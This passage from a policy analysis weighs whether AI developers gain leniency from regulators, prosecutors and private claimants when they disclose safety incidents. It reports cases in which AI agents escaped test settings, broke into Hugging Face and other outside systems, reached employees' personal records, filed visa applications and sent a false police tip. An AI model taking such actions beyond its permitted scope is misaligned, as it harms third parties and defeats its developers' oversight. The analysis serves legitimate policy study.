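The comparison is less impressive given what the developers shared. A company loses little when CAISI learns that its model is good at hacking, and may even benefit from the attention, but it risks much more by revealing that it ignored a warning or broke its own safety framework. A victim, outside researchers and the press first exposed several of the 2026 incidents, and none of the incidents described here is known to have come to light through CAISI. Some disclosures may have stayed confidential, so this is only weak evidence that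 developers told CAISI nothing.

The opposing view is that CAISI has nothing to offer companies in return for disclosure, so it learns only what they are willing to reveal. ARI (2026) made a similar argument in a September letter to Senate leaders, which many other organisations also signed. According to the letter, the leading developers' voluntary transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The signatories wanted mandatory standards and independent audits.

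This seems right about disclosures that would expose a developer to punishment, but it underrates CAISI's usefulness for other disclosures. A developer that has found strange behaviour but broken no rule and caused no harm has little need of leniency, and may well prefer to tell CAISI rather than a prosecutor. Such reports could reveal a pattern across companies before anything serious happens. The aviation scheme also suggests that the two views are compatible, since pilots needed both a recipient they didn't fear and a promise of leniency from the regulator that could punish them.

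Developers may also cooperate with CAISI because they fear that Congress will pass binding rules, and visible voluntary testing helps them argue that such rules are unnecessary. If so, CAISI's access to their models depends partly on a threat it doesn't control, and that access could shrink if the threat faded.

### Bills and an accord that could change CAISI's position

The largest change under discussion would add a body backed by civil penalties to the Commerce Department, which also houses the Center. On 24 September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the department to evaluate risks and set enforceable standards, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). The Senate had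 not scheduled a committee vote by early October.

At that rate, the penalty for a violation would pass SB 53's maximum of $1 million after four days and could reach $91 million after a year. Daily penalties can encourage disclosure even without leniency. Suppose a developer finds a violation after 30 days, when it owes up to $7.5 million. If it expects the violation to last a full year and has a 10% chance of being caught, staying silent has an expected cost of about $9.1 million. Disclosing and stopping on day 30 is cheaper, assuming no other liabilities. But if it can stop on day 30 without telling anyone, silence has an expected cost of only $750,000, and the authority would again have to waive over 90% of the penalty to make disclosure cheaper.

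The board would finally give the Commerce Department penalties it could waive. It could also make developers more cautious with CAISI if they thought its evaluators would pass their findings to the board. Congress could avoid this by keeping the two bodies' files separate and giving the board an explicit power to reduce penalties for developers that had already reported to CAISI.

In July, Warner had proposed a different bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, which deals with incident reports in more detail. It would have NIST set up a channel for voluntary reports of AI safety and security incidents. It defines a safety incident as an event that "materially increases the risk" of danger to life, health, property or the environment. That could include an escape that harmed nobody, which neither California nor the EU clearly requires developers to report.

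The bill would exempt these reports from federal and state public-records laws, and sharing them would not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection. NIST would publish anonymised incidents in a database after consulting the developer. But the section on reports gives no immunity from penalties and doesn't bar enforcers from using what a developer submits. The bill would also let researchers and civil society groups report a developer's incidents, which would raise p.

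The same bill would also require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. NIST would notify the US attorney general of violations, which would carry a fine of at least $100,000 a day. Before suing, the attorney general would have to give the company seven days to withdraw the model and provide access. A developer could rely in advance on this right to cure, but, like the EU's credit for commitments, it rewards correction rather than disclosure. NIST would also be both inviting companies to confess voluntarily and referring them for enforcement.

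Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were also discussing a broader bill in September, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, so it might create a federal penalty that could be waived for disclosure but remove California's.

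The White House has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, President Trump signed an accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's president. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out four layers of control that each company agreed to adopt:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, including against unintended hacking;
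- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the others and makes sure that the company fixes problems.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), and Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In the published accounts, reports of problems go to the company's own board, and the signatories do not promise to send them to CAISI. The accord does allow that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

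Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). If the White House starts handling AI incidents through this group, CAISI may find it harder to assure a developer that a report will stay within the Commerce Department.

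If the companies carry out the accord, the risk of discovery will rise, because more people will know when a model misbehaves and more documents will record it. An outside auditor's report is also harder to conceal than an engineer's message. The accord could increase a developer's liabilities too. A company that publicly promises these controls and then neglects them may face a claim that it deceived its customers, and CAISI would have no power to waive that claim.

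## Other enforcers and claimants that one authority's promise does not bind

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, usually handles claims that a company misled its customers about safety. Neither California's attorney general nor the European Commission can waive those claims. Federal prosecutors, other US states, national authorities in Europe and private claimants also decide for themselves whether to act, and several of them did so over the incidents that came to light in 2026.

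### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A developer that advertised its tests as well contained while its agents were reaching the internet might have deceived its users. If the agents also got into other people's accounts, the FTC might treat the testing as an unfair practice.

The FTC usually can't seek a fine for a first violation of this kind. It obtains an order that makes the company change its practices, often for 20 years, and can then ask a court for about $53,000 for each violation of the order. The FTC therefore has little in fines to waive when a developer first comes forward, though the developer may fear the long supervision more than a fine. The agency could offer a milder order or close its investigation, but it has no general leniency programme. The staff who handle a case also can't bind the commissioners,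 who vote on whether to sue.

### The Justice Department's written offer

In March 2026 the US Department of Justice published its first self-disclosure policy for all corporate crime except antitrust, which keeps its own leniency programme. If a company voluntarily discloses misconduct, cooperates fully and puts things right promptly, the Department will decline to prosecute it, "absent certain limited aggravating circumstances". Davis Polk's *DOJ announces self-disclosure policy for all criminal cases* explains that such a company pays no penalty and avoids a monitor, an outsider who supervises its conduct. It must still generally compensate victims and give up its profits from the offence.

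According to JD Supra's *Department of Justice Releases Nationwide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, the Department defines voluntary disclosure narrowly. The company must come forward promptly and in good faith, before the Department knows about the misconduct and before exposure is imminent. It also must not already have had a duty to tell the Department. If a whistleblower reaches the Department first, the company can still qualify by reporting within 120 days of the whistleblower's internal complaint. California's attorney general would need a similar rule.

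OpenAI would have had trouble meeting these conditions over the Hugging Face breach. The victim had published its account first, so prosecutors could have argued that exposure was imminent. A developer that found evidence in old test logs of an intrusion nobody had noticed would have a much better case.

Mondaq's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* notes that some disclosures made to other parts of government can still earn credit from DOJ. A developer that told CAISI first might therefore still qualify, although telling both agencies on the same day would be safer.

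Cooperation takes a lot of work. Beveridge & Diamond's *Department of Justice Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Criminal Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure* lists rolling updates, overseas evidence, staff discipline and root-cause analysis among the Department's expectations. Root-cause analysis would be particularly useful for AI, because METR had to leave OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's response out of the investigation.

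The offer protects the company but not its people. The Department says it wants these disclosures partly so that it can pursue guilty individuals quickly. The antitrust programme, by contrast, can protect executives who confess along with their company. An executive who ignored a warning about a model might be deciding whether to disclose evidence against themselves, which gives them a reason to delay.

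Prosecutors also keep discretion over whether to prosecute a company that is a repeat offender or whose misconduct was egregious or widespread. A company that made a "near-miss" disclosure, one that was honest but failed some condition, can receive a reduced fine instead. The Department lowered this discount in the March version from 75% to between 50% and 75%. For companies that qualify for none of these benefits, prosecutors decide the form of the settlement, its length and the penalty, according to Foley's *DOJ Announces First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

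A developer can't be sure which group it will fall into. Suppose it has no other liabilities, faces a 10% risk of discovery, and thinks there is a 20% chance that prosecutors will treat its disclosure as a near miss and halve the fine. Its expected fine is then 10% of the full amount whether it discloses or keeps quiet. A promise of no prosecution can therefore fail to encourage disclosure if developers think the exceptions are likely enough to apply.

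The policy binds the Department less firmly than a signed agreement would. Like most internal guidance for prosecutors, it gives companies no rights enforceable in court, and the Department can replace it at any time. Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) notes that the March policy replaced a programme that federal prosecutors in Manhattan had only recently announced. But prosecutors handle many corporate cases, and they would damage their own programme if they broke their word to a company that had plainly qualified. Covington's *DOJ Issues Department-Wide Criminal Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) calls the policy's wide application across the Department a significant step. One set of terms should at least make outcomes easier to predict.

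For AI developers, the bigger limitation is that the policy helps only where someone may have committed a federal crime. The most likely charge would be under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, but its offences generally require that a person knowingly or intentionally accessed a computer without permission. Engineers who told a model to attack a practice target inside a sealed test did not intend it to attack Hugging Face. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if staff had noticed a live attack and let it continue. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that experts are debating whether this law or the FTC's rules cover such hacks, and that existing law may give no clear answer.

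Careless testing is not in itself a federal crime, and neither is breaking SB 53 or the AI Act. Even if the Department declined to prosecute a developer, other authorities could still impose every penalty available to them.

Concealment can turn a civil matter into a criminal one, as it did at Uber. In 2016 hackers stole data on about 57 million Uber riders and drivers while the FTC was investigating an earlier breach. Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, hid the new breach from the agency, and in 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. The Justice Department agreed not to prosecute Uber itself, partly because its new management had chosen to investigate and disclose the breach. An AI developer that hides an incident from an agency already investigating the company could also risk prosecution, even if the incident itself was no crime.

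### New York and the other states

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it does not cover the 2026 incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments in early 2026 brought it much closer to SB 53. The most important difference is that developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A company that must report to New York within three days has little reason to take another twelve to decide what to tell California, since it should assume that officials in the two states talk to each other.

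The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The act doesn't reduce penalties for developers that disclose violations, but the attorney general can choose not to sue, or can settle, as Bonta can in California. If a developer admits to a first violation, the maximum penalty for its next one could triple. An offer of leniency in New York should therefore state that a disclosed violation doesn't count as a first violation.

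Every other state also has an attorney general and a consumer protection law. Attorneys general can form a coalition to investigate a company, and in principle the coalition could also make the company a joint offer of leniency. Without a joint offer, a developer would have to get a promise from each state separately, and would need to describe the incident to get it.

### National authorities in Europe

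Only the European Commission can enforce the AI Act's duties on model providers, so its position in Europe is much stronger than California's in the United States. But national authorities still enforce the Act against many products built on other companies' models. The maximum fine of 7% of turnover that Foo mentions in a Reuters report comes from the rules those authorities enforce. It applies to prohibited uses of AI, not to breaches of the duties on model providers.

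Data protection authorities are a more likely problem for a developer whose agents break into outside systems. Under the GDPR, they can fine a company up to 2% of worldwide turnover for poor security or a missed breach notification, and up to 4% for violating the regulation's basic principles. California alleges that some of OpenAI's agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). If a future incident exposed similar records about people in the EU, a data protection authority could open its own case, though it might first have to establish that the GDPR applied to an American company's test.

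These authorities may give credit for a voluntary disclosure, but they don't commit to a percentage beforehand, so a developer can't calculate how much leniency to expect.

EU law gives companies some protection against being fined twice. In *bpost* (2022), the Court of Justice allowed two authorities to fine a company for the same conduct only if clear rules made this foreseeable, the authorities coordinated, and the combined penalty was not excessive. These conditions limit the total penalty, but they may not help a company that has received leniency, because if the Commission waives its fine, there is no first fine to add to the second.

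National prosecutors can investigate hacking too. In Germany, where OpenAI's agents took over the programming wiki, prosecutors must in principle pursue offences for which they have sufficient evidence. There are some exceptions, but German prosecutors have less freedom to promise leniency than American prosecutors.

### Private claimants

A company that suffers a break-in can sue for its losses, and no public authority can waive that right on its behalf. Hugging Face is the obvious claimant, but Stanciuc reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents had entered their systems. The warnings are good practice because they let victims check for damage, but potential claimants also learn from them whom to sue.

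On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach. According to the summary of the complaint in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's computers without permission, or causing its agents to do so. LASST also relies on a state law, in force since January 2026, that stops defendants from arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

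Even with that defence barred, LASST must still prove knowledge under the computer crime law, and a court could find that OpenAI caused the attack without knowing about it. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* suggests that LASST hopes to meet this requirement by alleging that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and failed to restrain them. Evidence of when the company's staff noticed something wrong would therefore matter a great deal, and a frank incident report could contain it.

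LASST may also struggle to show that it is entitled to sue. The computer crime law gives a civil claim to owners and lessees of computers or data who suffered damage or loss, and the law on autonomous AI refers to harm "to the plaintiff". A nonprofit would need to show that it lost something or find another legal basis for suing. Even if the suit fails for this reason, it may still be a warning to other developers, because Hugging Face itself would not have this problem.

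Private claimants can show leniency by settling, and a developer could offer compensation in the letter that tells a victim about the break-in. But the developer can't get the victim's agreement before disclosing, and a settlement with one victim doesn't bind the others. Congress limited damages for cooperating companies in antitrust cases, but AI developers have no similar limit.

### What followed the disclosures

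The earliest official reaction was mild. On 31 July, the European Commission official who confirmed the two companies' early private notice added only that both would send more information and that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally".

American states moved faster. In early August, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird ordered OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* presents the breach as evidence of inadequate safeguards. Alabama's attorney general separately subpoenaed the company under consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*.

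The AI Office then followed up formally, sending its first information requests in late August. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked such requests to the summer's break-ins. The subjects relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) match the August questions, so Euronews may have been describing the same requests rather than a second round. The Euronews report included no response from either company.

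California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in September, according to his office, and subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September, the day after LASST sued. The FTC's investigation also became public that day, as Walker reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026). It had begun over the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

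On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *Scoop* (Curi, 2026). The FTC also planned to make executives testify. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

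A few days earlier, Anthropic had provided the clearest test of how the US government treats a company that comes forward. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, describe the company's disclosure that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic discovered incidents of this kind in late September and contacted the State Department on 8 October. Officials had processed none of the applications, and the model had not hacked the department's systems. Anthropic also published a report confirming several incidents, including a false tip to the Philadelphia police about a murder.

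The White House's Super Intelligence Force responded on 9 October, calling the use of government systems "unauthorized and fraudulent". It demanded full transparency and help for anyone harmed, and announced that all AI companies must report incidents immediately. It called the process "not optional" but did not specify a penalty for companies that failed to comply.

This mandate complicates the Justice Department's offer, because a developer's disclosure might no longer count as voluntary if prosecutors treated the mandate as a duty to tell the Department. That seems unlikely, since the mandate came from a task force, not a statute, but the Department could remove the doubt with one sentence of guidance.

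A developer that reports an incident to the task force is also telling the head of an agency that can sue, because FTC chair Andrew Ferguson co-chairs the task force. The FTC demanded documents less than a week after Anthropic's report. The demands can't have resulted from that report alone, since the investigation was already months old, but a cautious lawyer would notice the timing. The task force began work in mid-October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*) and could use the 120 days to explain what developers gain by reporting promptly.

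States continued to act against OpenAI in the autumn. Delaware's Department of Justice served the company with an investigative subpoena a year after approving its restructuring, as Baker reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026). California sued on 16 November, and OpenAI replied that it was working to address misaligned behaviour by its models, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

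### Whether candour earned anything

None of these authorities publicly credited either company for coming forward. The Commission's official only acknowledged the early notice. The Super Intelligence Force recorded that Anthropic had made contact, then warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". In its complaint, the California Attorney General's Office used OpenAI's admissions as evidence against the company.

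Officials could still have gone easier on a helpful company without announcing it, and no authority had imposed a fine over these incidents by early December. But the next developer can't take that leniency into account if it never hears about it.

The Hugging Face case is weak evidence about the effect of disclosure, because Hugging Face detected the attack itself. OpenAI identified the attacker, but Hugging Face or the police might well have found that out anyway. The state investigations and both lawsuits rest mainly on what the agents did and how OpenAI supervised them. If OpenAI had kept quiet and investigators had later traced the attack to it, it would probably have faced the same claims, plus an accusation of a cover-up. OpenAI's admission of more than 80 incidents is also weak evidence, because OpenAI made it to an office that was already investigating.

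Anthropic's visa applications are better evidence, because nothing in the published accounts suggests that the State Department had noticed them before the disclosure. The disclosure brought a public rebuke within about a day but no known penalty, and a developer might reasonably be willing to accept a rebuke.

The FTC and the AI Office sent demands to both Anthropic and OpenAI, even though Anthropic had disclosed its three summer intrusions itself, while OpenAI's largest incident came to light through its victim. The state subpoenas and the California lawsuit targeted OpenAI. Anthropic's candour may have helped it, but the difference could equally reflect the scale of the Hugging Face attack, which involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days.

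A victim, independent researchers and reporters each exposed one of OpenAI's incidents, which suggests that the risk of discovery is fairly high when an agent reaches outside systems. But this sample leaves out incidents that nobody exposed. According to Bot Mutiny, the EU's panel of independent scientists told Virkkunen in October that many incidents may be going unreported.

### The calculation with other liabilities

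The antitrust example had a fine of €120 million, a 10% risk of discovery and other liabilities of €20 million. The same figures can illustrate a developer's position, though they aren't an estimate of any real company's exposure. Even if the authority waives the whole fine, which is all it can waive, disclosure costs the developer €20 million, while silence has an expected cost of €14 million.

| Change to the example | Cost of disclosing with full immunity | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
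|---|---|---|---|
| None | €20 million | €14 million | Silence |
| Risk of discovery rises to 20% | €20 million | €28 million | Disclosure |
| Concealment carries an extra €50 million penalty | €20 million | €19 million | Silence |
| Concealment carries an extra €120 million penalty | €20 million | €26 million | Disclosure |
| Another enforcer also waives its €12 million share | €8 million | €14 million | Disclosure |

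Full immunity starts to work when the risk of discovery passes L/(F + L), which here is about 14%. That is not much above 10%, so a modest improvement in detection could be enough. But the authority would then have to waive almost all of the fine, and even at a 20% risk it would have to waive more than 93%.

A penalty for concealment, C, adds to the cost of silence only. With full immunity for a developer that comes forward, disclosure pays when

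L < p(F + L + C).

At a 10% risk of discovery, C must exceed €60 million. California's and New York's penalties for failing to report are far too small for that, but the Commission could in principle impose a high enough penalty on a large provider.

The example assumes that everyone discovers the facts together, but a victim is often more likely to find out than a regulator. Suppose the developer owes the whole €20 million to one company, which has an 80% chance of tracing the break-in by itself, while the authority's chance stays at 10%. Silence then has an expected cost of €28 million, made up of €12 million for the fine and €16 million for the victim's claim. This is more than the cost of disclosure, because the developer will probably have to pay the victim anyway. Other liabilities therefore discourage disclosure most when the people the developer owes would never find out without it.

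Doubt about whether the developer broke the law also matters once it has other liabilities. Without them, doubt reduces the expected costs of disclosure and silence by the same proportion. But suppose there is only a 30% chance of a violation, and the developer would owe the other €20 million whether or not it broke the law. Silence then has an expected cost of €5.6 million, and full immunity makes disclosure less expensive than silence only if the risk of discovery exceeds about 36%. The Justice Department is in roughly this position when it offers not to prosecute something that probably wasn't a crime.

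The last row of the table shows that two authorities together can make disclosure cheaper than silence, which one authority can't do alone, but the developer must trust both. If it sees a 5% chance that each will break its promise and collect in full, the expected cost of disclosure rises from €8 million to €14.6 million, and silence is again slightly cheaper.
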